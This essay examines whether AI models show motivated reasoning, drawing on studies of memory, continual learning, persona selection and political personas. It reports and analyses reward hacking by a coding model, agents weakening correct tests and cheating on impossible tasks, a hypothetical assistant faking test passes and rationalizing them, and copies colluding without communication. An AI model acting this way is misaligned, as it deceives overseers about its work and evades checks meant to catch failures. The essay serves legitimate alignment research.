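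Howe and Carroll see no reason why other models should behave differently, but say that more extensive training in reasoning might make a model less susceptible. They also doubt that a major developer would train a model entirely on rewards that conflict with its later instructions, and ask what would happen if only 5% of the training did. The example of the two styles suggests that the result depends on whether the model can recognize that 5%. Suppose that on 5% of requests, graders reward the self-serving style 80% of the time and the even-handed style 40% of the time, and that on the rest they reward the self-serving style 40% of the time and the even-handed style 50%. Overall, the self-serving style earns the reward 42% of the time and the even-handed style 49.5%, so a model that treats every request alike will become more even-handed, while a model that can recognize the 5% will become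 self-serving there and even-handed elsewhere.

The preference that Howe and Carroll trained is stored in the weights, so it reappears in every new context, and it tilts the model's reasoning toward one answer even when the instructions favour the other. It may still be a habit rather than a want. A network could learn to recommend the earlier payoff and, separately, to write text that sounds consistent with its instructions, and together these would produce the arguments that the judge flagged. A want would also affect what the model did when its usual route to the favoured answer was blocked, but in these tasks the model could only make a recommendation. Telling a want from a habit requires experiments in which the model has to find a new way to the same end.

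Training could also produce a model that pursues reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several versions, such as a model that chooses whatever will earn the most reward in the current training episode, and notes that real models would probably be mixtures. A reward-seeking model would gain little from motivated reasoning about its graders. It would do best by accurately judging what they will accept and then writing whatever argument earns the reward, so its reports would be biased but its private estimate could stay accurate. Llama's behaviour doesn't suggest this, because it kept defending the early payoff even when instructed to do the opposite. One would expect that if training had attached the preference to the payoff rather than to pleasing the judge.

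## One continuous life in one body, and separate runs of a fixed network

The preference Howe and Carroll trained into Llama was present in every conversation, but each argument Llama wrote to defend it was lost when that conversation ended. People keep both the preference and the arguments. A man who has persuaded himself that his drinking is under control still remembers the excuse the next morning and can add to it.

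### Twenty biased sessions

Suppose a man hopes that a food supplement will cure his back pain. He starts at even odds and spends some evenings reading about it. Each favourable article multiplies his odds by 1.2, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.2. A fair search would find about equal numbers of each and leave his odds about even. But he tends to stop reading when the favourable articles are one ahead, and each evening that ends this way multiplies his odds by 1.2.

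After one evening the odds are 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%, which hardly matters. After ten evenings they are about 6 to 1, and after twenty they are 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, a probability of 97%. He made the same small mistake each evening by treating that evening's articles as a fair sample, which is easy to do once he remembers the conclusion better than how he stopped reading.

The bias may also grow. By the second week, confirmation bias may lead him to find fault with unfavourable articles that he would have accepted in the first week. If each of the last ten evenings multiplies the odds by 1.3, he ends at about 85 to 1. Strong evidence can still lower his confidence, as Kunda's account requires. But if his back gets much worse and he divides odds of 38 to 1 by ten in response, he still favours the supplement by nearly 4 to 1.

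His concepts may change along with his beliefs. Byrnes argues in *Valence & Beliefs* that valence is one of the features the brain uses to sort things into categories. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is therefore liable to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. If that is right, the man with back pain may come to think that the unfavourable trials weren't really trials of the supplement, because the dose was wrong or the patients were too old. He then won't think of them the next time he asks himself what the trials found.

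This kind of accumulation requires a brain that keeps learning. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually. A person can therefore remember one evening's reading without losing older memories, and many evenings of reading can slowly change what they take for granted.

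A language model with the same habit of stopping early would also finish its first session at 1.2 to 1. If its developers then clear the context, it starts the second session at even odds and again finishes at 1.2 to 1, so the slight bias in each session doesn't accumulate over twenty sessions. If the model instead saves its odds in a note and starts each session from that note, it reaches 38 to 1 on the twentieth, as the man does. It can also reach those odds without notes by doing all twenty searches in one long context. Whether a model differs from a person here depends on what the system around the network stores.

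### What deployed systems keep

Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes deployed agents as "largely" static. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data, the data on what happens when people put a model to work. It compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

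One substitute is a longer context, into which developers might fit six months of experience in a job. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work, because the stored material would keep growing with every user and every month. But contexts are already long enough for a bias to build up inside one. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's answers or actions after it has taken in more text. This includes text from ordinary reading and research as well as attempts to persuade the model, so the definition would also apply to an agent that had persuaded itself of something.

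Memory files carry information from one context to another. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a system in which an agent reads and writes its memories as ordinary files. Several agents can share a store, and a developer might let every agent in a company read one store while each user's agent writes to its own. In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming", described in its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). A scheduled process goes through past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes or methods that agents have converged on, and reorganizes the memories accordingly. Developers can review the changes or let them take effect automatically. This should help when agents converge on a good method, but if the coding assistant had excused the same failing test in many sessions, the process might record the excuse as the team's normal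 practice.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does update its model's weights from use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

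Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. The training program at first discarded any case in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

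Even so, Composer does not remember its experiences as a person does. Each update averages over billions of tokens from many users, so a biased conclusion about one customer's software would mostly be lost. A bias such as sounding confident about untested code would survive if it earned rewards from customers in general.

Most developers revise their models less often. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as a series of stages that continues after release as developers produce new versions, and in which each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established. This erosion could weaken a misaligned drive as easily as a useful skill. In one study the paper reviews, training a model on a sequence of new tasks eroded its safety training.

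Some experiments go further than any of these products. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers let a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

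### When agents rely on their own notes

Memory files can spread a bias even when they record legitimate work. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared sessions with and without memory in six leading models, including several Claude models and GPT-5.6. In one experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests and wrote notes about the work. Agents with these notes later weakened correct tests that had caught broken safeguards. The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model cannot pass honestly, and the increase was larger in the stronger Sonnet and Opus models.

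This closely resembles the coding assistant with a strong push toward passing tests, except that the notes alone produced the push, without any training. Other experiments in the study had similar results. When users asked agents not to bother confirming minor coding chores, the agents later skipped confirmation in high-stakes simulated tasks. Agents that remembered users coming to them for emotional support judged mathematical work, arguments and poems too generously. When users had described being harmed by uncritical feedback, the agents became too harsh.

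Calling this motivated reasoning would be a stretch. Notes made the agents more lenient in one case and harsher in another, and the simplest explanation is that the agents applied a lesson too widely. But the man with back pain doesn't need a wish either. His odds can compound once he has a habit of stopping early and a memory that records only the result. The experiments show that current models will carry a slant from one session into unrelated work, and a bias caused by a drive could carry over in the same way.

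For the slant to grow, the agent must also act on a note in a way that produces more support for it. *Belief Memory* (2026) calls this "self-reinforcing error" and gives the example of an agent that tries an online service several times and gets no response. The agent records that the service has failed, avoids it in later sessions, and so never discovers that it is working again. The paper proposes that the agent store several possible explanations, such as a temporary limit on requests, with a probability for each, and occasionally try the service again.

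When an AI system's notes record uncertain conclusions as plain facts, a bias can grow faster than it would in a person. Suppose that the coding assistant ends a session at odds of 1.2 to 1 that a test is faulty and writes "the test is faulty". If it takes that sentence at face value in the next session and starts at 10 to 1, one note has had as much effect as thirteen evenings of reading had on the man with back pain. Rewriting the notes may not remove the error. *KEEPER* (2026) deals with claims that are already wrong in a model's memory and survive each time the model rewrites it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule affects an agent's later work, which the agent then summarizes into the same rule. The paper adds that such errors do not inevitably grow.

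Developers can at least read the memory file. Anthropic's system logs which agent and session each memory came from, and lets developers restore an earlier version. Nobody can return the man with back pain to how he was the evening before he started reading. But this access helps only if someone looks, and a note about a faulty test will look unremarkable to anyone who doesn't check the test.

### Moving experience into the weights

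If models learned from experience in their weights, deleting the notes would no longer be enough. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the leading methods for this kind of learning, SDFT. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate expert-written text, which often damages its existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. SDFT has the model learn from itself instead.

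It uses two copies of the model. The "teacher" reads a question together with an expert's answer to it, and the "student" reads only the question. The student writes an answer of its own, and the training program compares how probable each copy finds each token. The quantity to minimize is the average, over the student's answers, of

log [π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*, *c*)],

where *x* is the question, *c* is the expert's answer, *y* is the answer that the student wrote, and π is the probability that the model gives it. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the update makes the student more likely to write it. When the copies agree everywhere, the average is zero and the student has learned to answer as if it had seen the expert's example. (Shenfeld and colleagues got better results in practice from a variant that weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities.)

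The method works because a model can usually do much better when it has an example to read. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, solved 42% of problems about using software tools without a demonstration, and 100% when it could read one for each problem. With a demonstration, its answers also stayed closer to its usual answers than the answers of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way did.

Shenfeld and colleagues used SDFT to teach Qwen about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. The model got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for a model that could read the relevant article. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. With SDFT, it also learned three skills in turn, in science, medicine and tool use, and kept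 each one while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost the earlier skills. But SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, which was too weak to be a good teacher.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a newer Qwen model. Only a modified SDFT, in which the teacher was the model as it stood before the latest stage of training, finished at or above the model's original scores on all three tasks in the sequence. But methods of this family had trouble replacing facts that had gone out of date between monthly copies of Wikipedia, because keeping a model close to its earlier state preserves its mistakes as well as its knowledge.

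SDFT could in principle move a biased conclusion into the weights, because the teacher's extra text doesn't have to come from an expert. Suppose the teacher reads a note from a biased session and answers with odds of 1.2 to 1 in favor of that session's conclusion. The student learns to give the same odds without the note. If the updated model then runs another biased session and becomes the next teacher, its student learns to give odds of 1.44 to 1. After twenty rounds the odds are about 38 to 1, even if developers have deleted every note.

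Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left learning from users' conversations to future work. One side effect they found suggests how a model might inherit an opinion from its teacher. Their student models sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had no text to read, because the teacher had used the phrase. The researchers dealt with this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer in training, but an inherited opinion would be harder to spot.

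Other researchers are already trying to turn agents' memories into weights. *Cortex* (2026) writes what is in a model's context into new parameters that take part in its ordinary computation. *ENGRAM* (2026) allows memories to be removed only after comparing the updated model without them to the old model with them. This is a sensible check on whether the model has absorbed a lesson, but it would reveal a bad lesson only if the test questions exposed it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an experience spread across the weights is much harder to trace or delete than a record in a file. Further training may hide the experience without removing it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that no longer showed a learned fact in their answers sometimes still gave it a raised probability.

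As of late 2026, a person's bias compounds naturally, while a model's bias compounds only if developers have given the model a memory, as more and more of them are doing.

### One body for every desire

People are also more unified than AI systems at any given moment. A person cannot walk to the fridge and stay in bed at the same time. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called the nerves that drive the muscles the "final common path", because many reflexes have to act through them. A dog, for example, cannot scratch with a hind leg while standing on it. Human desires similarly have to share one pair of hands, one mouth and, for most purposes, one stream of attention.

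Because a person can do only one thing at a time, a slightly stronger desire can completely control what she does. Suppose that a woman's wish to finish some work has a strength of 5 and her wish to eat has a strength of 4. She spends the next nine minutes typing, rather than typing for five and eating for four. Her eyes are on the screen and her thoughts are on the next paragraph, which makes the work still more absorbing, and she scarcely thinks of lunch. She uses her memory, vocabulary and ability to plan for the work, but would have used them for lunch if her wish to eat had been slightly stronger. The wish to work only had to be stronger at that moment, and her other aims may still guide her later.

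The body also ends the takeover. If her hunger grows by 1 an hour, it matches the pull of the work after an hour and then exceeds it. Meanwhile, tiredness makes the work less attractive. Once she has eaten, food loses its appeal and something else takes over. Even a cocaine binge stops when the drug or the user's strength runs out. It may start again the next day, but in the hours between, the addict can see what is happening and perhaps ask for help.

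All of a person's desires also depend on the same body and the same life. If a man crashes his car while drunk, he loses whatever he hoped to get from drinking and from his marriage. This gives him a reason to restrain any desire that endangers the rest. But having one life also gives him a lot to defend, including his reputation. The people who heard him say last year that he could stop drinking whenever he liked will remember it.

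A language model has something like the final common path, since everything that training has put into the network has to act through the choice of one next token. Suppose the coding assistant meets a test it can't pass, and it starts an honest report 60% of the time and a special case to fool the test 40% of the time. Later lines tend to follow from the first ones, so a single run may be as one-sided as a person's behavior over an afternoon. Over a thousand runs, though, about 400 will start with the special case. The model's weaker tendency therefore shows up immediately in some of the runs, whereas a person has to act on a weaker desire at a later time.

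Hunger doesn't interrupt the coding assistant's work on the test, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state that could wear off. The assistant stops when the tests pass, when it runs out of its allotted tokens, or when someone intervenes.

Developers can remove much of the bottleneck as well. In Anthropic's multi-agent system, a lead agent divides a job among other agents that work at the same time on shared files. One could look for an honest repair while another looked for a reason to drop the test. Both could finish before the lead agent decided which result to use. A biased lead agent could still choose the excuse, but it would at least have a finished alternative to compare it with, which people with a strong desire rarely have.

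### Reasons from half a brain

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, each hemisphere receives mainly what appears on the opposite side of the patient's point of gaze, and controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere also controls speech. If motivated reasoning or rationalization depended on a unified mind, we would expect these patients to show less of it.

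In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once. His left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. When they asked him to choose related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, which his left hemisphere, the one that could talk, had not seen. When they asked him about his choices, he replied at once that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In similar tests, researchers showed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up and, when they asked why, gave an ordinary reason such as wanting a drink.

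Gazzaniga concluded from studies of split-brain patients that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does. The patients seemed to believe their explanations and had little to gain from one answer over another. People can therefore rationalize an act even when the part of the brain that explains it has no access to the part that began it. If anything, the separation makes rationalization more likely, because the true reason isn't available.

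AI systems made up of separate runs are in a similar position. An agent may have to describe to a customer a change that another copy made to a shared file. It knows what changed but not why, so it will probably write the most plausible reason. An agent that resumes its own work from a short summary has the same difficulty explaining its earlier decisions.

The case is weaker evidence about recruitment, because the right hemisphere chose the shovel without help from the left, and the explanation about the chicken shed came afterwards. The patients also remained partly unified, since both hemispheres depended on the same blood and stomach and moved together. Researchers dispute how divided the patients were. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could say whether something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and respond with either hand, although they could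 not compare objects on opposite sides. The surgery separates two streams of information inside one body, and no operation has shown what would happen if each desire had its own body.

### Many copies with one disposition

Thousands of copies of the coding assistant may be running at once, each in its own context, and when one ends, the others are unaffected. A scientist who has defended a theory for twenty years stands to lose friends, funding and a flattering picture of herself, while a copy that started work ten minutes ago has no friends and no earlier statements to live up to. The copy may still reason in a motivated way, but if people deceive themselves mainly to protect a reputation, it lacks most of their reason for doing so.

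Developers can also have a fresh copy of a model check work without access to the reasoning behind it, which people can't do with their own work. In a feature that Anthropic calls "outcomes", a separate grader checks an agent's work in its own context, so that the agent's reasoning does not influence it. Anthropic says that the feature raised task success by up to 10 points in its own tests. The idea is sound, although these tests did not measure bias.

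A fresh context removes only the bias that came from the old context. If the grader is a copy of the same model, it still has any bias that training put into the weights, so it may accept the same excuse that the first copy found good enough. Suppose that each reviewer misses a bad excuse 20% of the time. Three reviewers with independent errors would all miss it only 0.8% of the time, but three copies that always make the same errors would still all miss it 20% of the time. Real copies should fall somewhere in between, because their contexts differ and tokens are chosen partly at random. However, *KEEPER* cites earlier work that found consistent errors across independent samples from language models.

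People who consult several copies of a model can also compound a bias themselves. If someone asks the model the same question in twenty new conversations and treats each reply as independent evidence worth 1.2 to 1, they will calculate combined evidence of 38 to 1. But the replies may all reflect one slight bias from training, in which case they are together worth only 1.2 to 1.

The absence of a lifelong stake is therefore only partly reassuring, because it removes motives that come from a personal history but leaves those that come from training. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, Llama argued for the earlier payoff even though it had no reputation to protect.

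Copies with the same drive may also act alike without communicating. Human embezzlers who want accomplices have to find them, and risk exposure each time they ask. If a thousand copies of the coding assistant all met an impossible test, they could write much the same special case at around the same time, and there would be no messages to intercept. A shared memory would make this easier, because once one copy found a persuasive excuse, the others could reuse it.

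Copies that act alike may still not work together. If each copy is driven to get its own tests to pass, one may delete a file that another needs, and two may compete for the same machine. They would have a reason to help one another only if the drive concerned something outside their own runs, such as keeping a particular program in use, because any copy's success would then count as success for all.

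Shared weights also let developers correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with a human population. If they find the fault and manage to train it out, they can replace every copy within hours, as Cursor's five-hour cycle shows. A new fault that gets through the tests can spread just as quickly.

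## Learned imitation of human self-justification

When Howe and Carroll rewarded Llama for choosing the earlier payoff, it could already write a plausible case for impatience, presumably because its pre-training text contains many people making one. Diaries, court statements, online arguments and novels are full of people defending what they wanted to believe. A network that has learned to predict this writing can produce self-justification on almost any subject, even when the network has no bias toward the conclusion. Some of what looks like motivated reasoning in a model may therefore be an imitation of human motivated reasoning.

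### The words, the pattern and the process

In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji describes a smoker who learns about the dangers of smoking. He is likely to find fault with the evidence or remind himself of his chain-smoking 90-year-old grandmother rather than quit. A model could copy what he says, when he says it, or the process that leads him to say it.

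Any current model can write the line about the grandmother if someone asks for a smoker's diary, just as a novelist who has never smoked can. A model can also describe a motive that it almost certainly doesn't have, so a written confession is weak evidence of a motive. Researchers at Anthropic once wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and let the model continue. It wrote "making paperclips" and went on to consider how to keep this hidden. Paperclips are a stock goal of runaway AIs in stories, and the researchers found it extremely implausible that any of Claude's post-training had encouraged that goal.

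A model that imitates human self-justification produces it in the circumstances where people would. When it portrays a smoker, it finds fault with a study linking smoking to lung cancer but accepts an equally good study of something the smoker doesn't care about. When it portrays a non-smoker, it accepts both. Most experiments that compare models with people look for this kind of pattern.

If a model had learned the process of human self-justification, and not only the pattern of people's excuses, something in it would function as a goal and steer its search for reasons. The difference should show when the usual excuses no longer work. Suppose a smoker defends his habit by citing a grandmother who smoked and stayed healthy. She then dies of lung cancer, and he reads a study that answers his other doubts. If he still wants to smoke, he will look for another reason, perhaps one so specific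 to his own life that nobody has written it down. A model with the same process would also find new reasons in situations unlike its training text, and would look for opposing reasons if its goal were reversed. A model that had learned only the pattern should do worse as the situation became less familiar.

The line between imitating self-justification and reasoning toward a preferred conclusion isn't sharp, because a network can extend a well-learned pattern to cases it has never seen. If a model behaved in every test as though a goal were steering its reasoning, calling this "only a pattern" wouldn't change how we should expect it to behave. The practical question is how far the behaviour extends to new cases.

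### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest account of how imitation shapes an AI assistant. The first of its two claims is that networks learn in pre-training to simulate many kinds of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They have to, because predicting what a character will do requires some idea of what the character believes and wants. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue that story well, a network must keep track of the fact that David wants the job and Linda doesn't know it.

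The second claim is that post-training refines one of these personas, called "the Assistant", and that users mostly interact with this character. Post-training is then evidence about who the Assistant is. When developers train the network to give a certain response, characters who would respond that way become more probable and others less so.

An example with invented numbers shows how a little training could change the Assistant's whole character. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer is three times as likely to plant an unrequested security flaw. After six training examples with planted flaws, the odds still favor the conscientious programmer, by 1,000 to 729. After the seventh, they favor the malicious one, by 2,187 to 1,000. A real gradient update has a much smaller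 effect, and Marks and colleagues think that treating training purely as weighing evidence is somewhat too strong.

This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks also expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, though the training examples never mentioned either. People who sabotage code unasked are more likely than others to be malicious, so training on sabotage makes a malicious Assistant more probable, and its malice appears in unrelated conversations. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic bird names sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and stated that the United States had 38 states.

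The explanation is easier to give after seeing the result than before. Most insecure code comes from people who are careless or badly taught, so the same explanation could have covered models that had only become sloppy. Betley's training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness, since many introduce flaws for no evident reason, but how much worse is a matter of judgment.

Two other findings are harder to explain any other way. When the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned, even though the code is the same. Writing insecure code on request suggests that a programmer is obliging rather than malicious. Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Strengthening it makes the model behave worse, and suppressing it makes the model behave better. It is also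 active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the narrow training drew on characters the model could already portray.

The persona selection model applies directly to the coding assistant with a strong push toward passing tests. Suppose post-training happened to reward a few special cases written to fool a test. The network may learn from this that the Assistant is the kind of programmer who fakes results. In the training text, such programmers also assure their managers that everything is fine. The Assistant would then pick up this habit of self-justification too, even though training never rewarded it.

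But the argument from people to AI concerns a mostly cooperative model with one bad drive, whereas in Betley's experiments on emergent misalignment the model's whole character changed for the worse. For the drive to stay confined, the network would have to settle on a character who is decent apart from one weakness. Human writing has many such characters, like the honest bookkeeper who gambles or the devoted father who drinks, and they are often very ingenious about the one thing they want. If training selected one of them, the network could acquire recruitment from descriptions of people, without the bodily needs or dopamine signals that may cause it in people. This is possible under the persona selection model, but no experiment has yet shown it.

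### Who would have the motive

If an AI assistant has a motive, the motive might belong to the Assistant character or to the network that portrays the character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network itself has agency, by which they roughly mean preferences about the future and the ability to act on them. The answer affects how to interpret a case where a coding assistant fakes a test result and writes a smooth explanation of why the result is acceptable.

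On the "operating system" view, the network has no aims and runs the Assistant character as a computer runs a program, so any motive for the fake result is the Assistant's. Since the Assistant is built from human writing, human psychology should be a fairly good guide to that motive, and studying the character's traits should reveal the danger.

The opposite view takes its name from the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. On this view, the network has its own aims and uses the Assistant character as a mask. The motive behind a piece of reasoning is the network's, and might be something no person has ever wanted. The smooth explanation it gives is part of the mask. Evidence about how people deceive themselves would be of little use in understanding this reasoning, because the reasoner would not resemble a person.

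Another view is that a second, human-like persona plays the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, and may covertly let its own interests shape the performance. Or the network may be generating a story in which a helpful assistant eventually turns bad. The Assistant could then fake a result without having planned to, because the story had reached that point.

The "router" view lies between the extremes and is the most interesting for motivated reasoning. On this view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character appears. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray Alice lying, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob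 truthfully says that he doesn't know. In the second case, the system misleads people even though none of its characters is dishonest.

The coding assistant could do something similar if, after a test failed, the network switched to imitating a less observant programmer who saw nothing wrong with the result. A reader of the chain of thought would find only sincere reasoning. This resembles the illusion of objectivity in Kunda's account, because in both cases the selection is separate from the reasoning and only the reasoning is visible.

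In a small experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in a user's voice that offered the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant working out a simple probability, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water as harmfully as possible. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the model systematically favoured the result that would lead to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the same network gave each result about half the time.

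A prediction about a fair coin that leans toward the preferred outcome looks much like wishful thinking. It also counts against the strictest version of the operating system view, because the text was the user's and not the Assistant's. But the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The shoggoth view also has evidence against it, since outside conversations, post-trained models mostly continue a text as a pre-trained network would, with no sign of a consistent aim. Marks and colleagues think the evidence so far does little to decide between the views, which seems right.

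They also expect that much heavier post-training would create more room for agency that doesn't come from any persona, although they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025. So a preference that reinforcement learning has put into the weights, like Llama's for the earlier payoff, might not belong to any recognizable character.

### Political identities on request

People are most reliably biased about questions that divide the groups they belong to. Psychologists call this identity-protective cognition, the tendency to judge evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group and one's self-image as a member. A person's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on the law, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with all of them about it, so she has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right.

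*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model shows motivated reasoning when a prompt gives it an identity. The study used eight language models, some open and some proprietary, and eight personas covering four political and socio-demographic attributes. In two tasks taken from studies of people, the models had to tell accurate headlines from misinformation and interpret numerical evidence from scientific studies, including evidence about gun control.

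Such evidence is useful here because the obvious reading can be wrong. In an invented example, crime fell in 120 of the 200 cities that banned concealed handguns and in 40 of the 50 cities that did not. A reader who hopes the ban worked may stop after noticing that 120 is more than 40, while one who hopes it failed has a reason to calculate the rates and find that crime fell in 60% of the cities with a ban and 80% of those without one.

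Dash and colleagues found that models given a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret the gun-control evidence correctly when the correct answer suited their assigned politics. For instance, if a model interpreted unwelcome evidence correctly 40% of the time, a 90% increase would mean interpreting welcome evidence correctly 76% of the time. Both figures are the largest effects found, so the typical effects were smaller. Prompts intended to remove the bias were largely ineffective.

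These results show that models can copy the pattern of identity-protective cognition. They are much weaker evidence that models share the process behind it, because a prompt that assigns a political identity doesn't give the model any social ties to lose. The debiasing prompts may have failed because the bias is hard to remove, or because the models were portraying partisans accurately, since partisans who are told to be objective usually think they already are. One way to find out would be to tell a model mid-task to drop the persona and judge the same evidence again. If the bias vanished at once, the model had been portraying a partisan.

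### Four human studies without personas

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, looked for the same bias in models with no assigned identity and didn't find it. These models were finished assistants, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the study doesn't show how a network reasons before post-training. The paper calls them "base" models, a term that usually means networks that have had only pre-training.

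Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and questions as in four earlier studies, in which 8,558 people had given their opinions on topics such as an energy law, fracking, immigration and tax cuts. They compared the average answers across all the experimental conditions. The original researchers had encouraged directional goals in some participants, using methods such as warning them that they would have to justify their party affiliation or stressing how far apart the parties were. They had encouraged accuracy goals in others, using methods such as asking them to justify their opinions.

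In a first version with seven models, the models' answers hardly followed people's. Answers from two models, o3-mini and Mistral 8x7B, had significant positive correlations with people's in the study of the energy law (0.58 and 0.56), but neither correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the study that covered oil drilling and immigration, Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers tended to move in the opposite direction from people's (−0.61). A later version with ten models came to the same conclusion. Some models often failed to answer, which left too few responses for some comparisons.

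Two of the studies also asked how strong the arguments on each side were. People's average opinions closely followed their ratings of the arguments, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The correlation was weaker in every model that gave enough answers, although the best model came close to the human result in one study. On Kunda's account, people reach the conclusion they want by building a case that seems good enough to support it. In many of these models, opinions and argument ratings were only moderately correlated, so even if something had biased the opinions, the ratings would not have shifted with them as they do in people.

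The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Warning people that they will have to justify their party affiliation works only if they have one. Models without a persona tend to lean slightly left, so Pate and colleagues compared them with Democrats where the original results were split by party, but a slight lean is not a party affiliation. They also gave models the demographic profiles of the participants in one study and still didn't find the human pattern. But that study was about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and it encouraged directional reasoning mainly by casting doubt on the science, so it was not a strong test of how a political identity would affect the models.

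Dash and colleagues looked for a bias in the expected direction, while Pate and colleagues required the models' answers to rise and fall with people's across a dozen or more conditions. Models seem able to meet the first standard but not the second. They can broadly imitate a partisan, but they miss most of the detail of when people are biased and by how much. The original studies appeared between 2013 and 2016, early enough to be in the training text, but the models cannot simply have been repeating the published findings, because a model that had memorized them should have matched them better.

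### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) didn't assign the model a persona in *Kernels of Selfhood*, so the bias they found looked like the model's own. They used a standard method from cognitive dissonance research, in which people write an essay against their own views and then tend to shift their opinion toward what they wrote. People are more likely to change their minds if they think they chose to write the essay. Someone whose employer ordered her to write it can explain her behaviour by the order, and she usually keeps her opinion.

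In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. After each essay, it rated him on four questions, on topics such as his leadership and his effect on Russia. The instructions were to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", based on its broad knowledge. Even so, the favourable essays raised its ratings by about one standard deviation compared with the statistics essays, and the unfavourable ones lowered them by about as much.

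The second experiment had 900 runs and varied whether the model was given a choice. Half of the prompts told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, but added that one kind would be more useful. The other half assigned one. With a choice, the model's ratings moved by 1.24 standard deviations after favourable essays and 1.09 after unfavourable ones. Without a choice, they moved by 0.95 and 0.81. The shift was about a third larger when the model had nominally chosen. Essays written by choice might have been more persuasive, so Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the difference.

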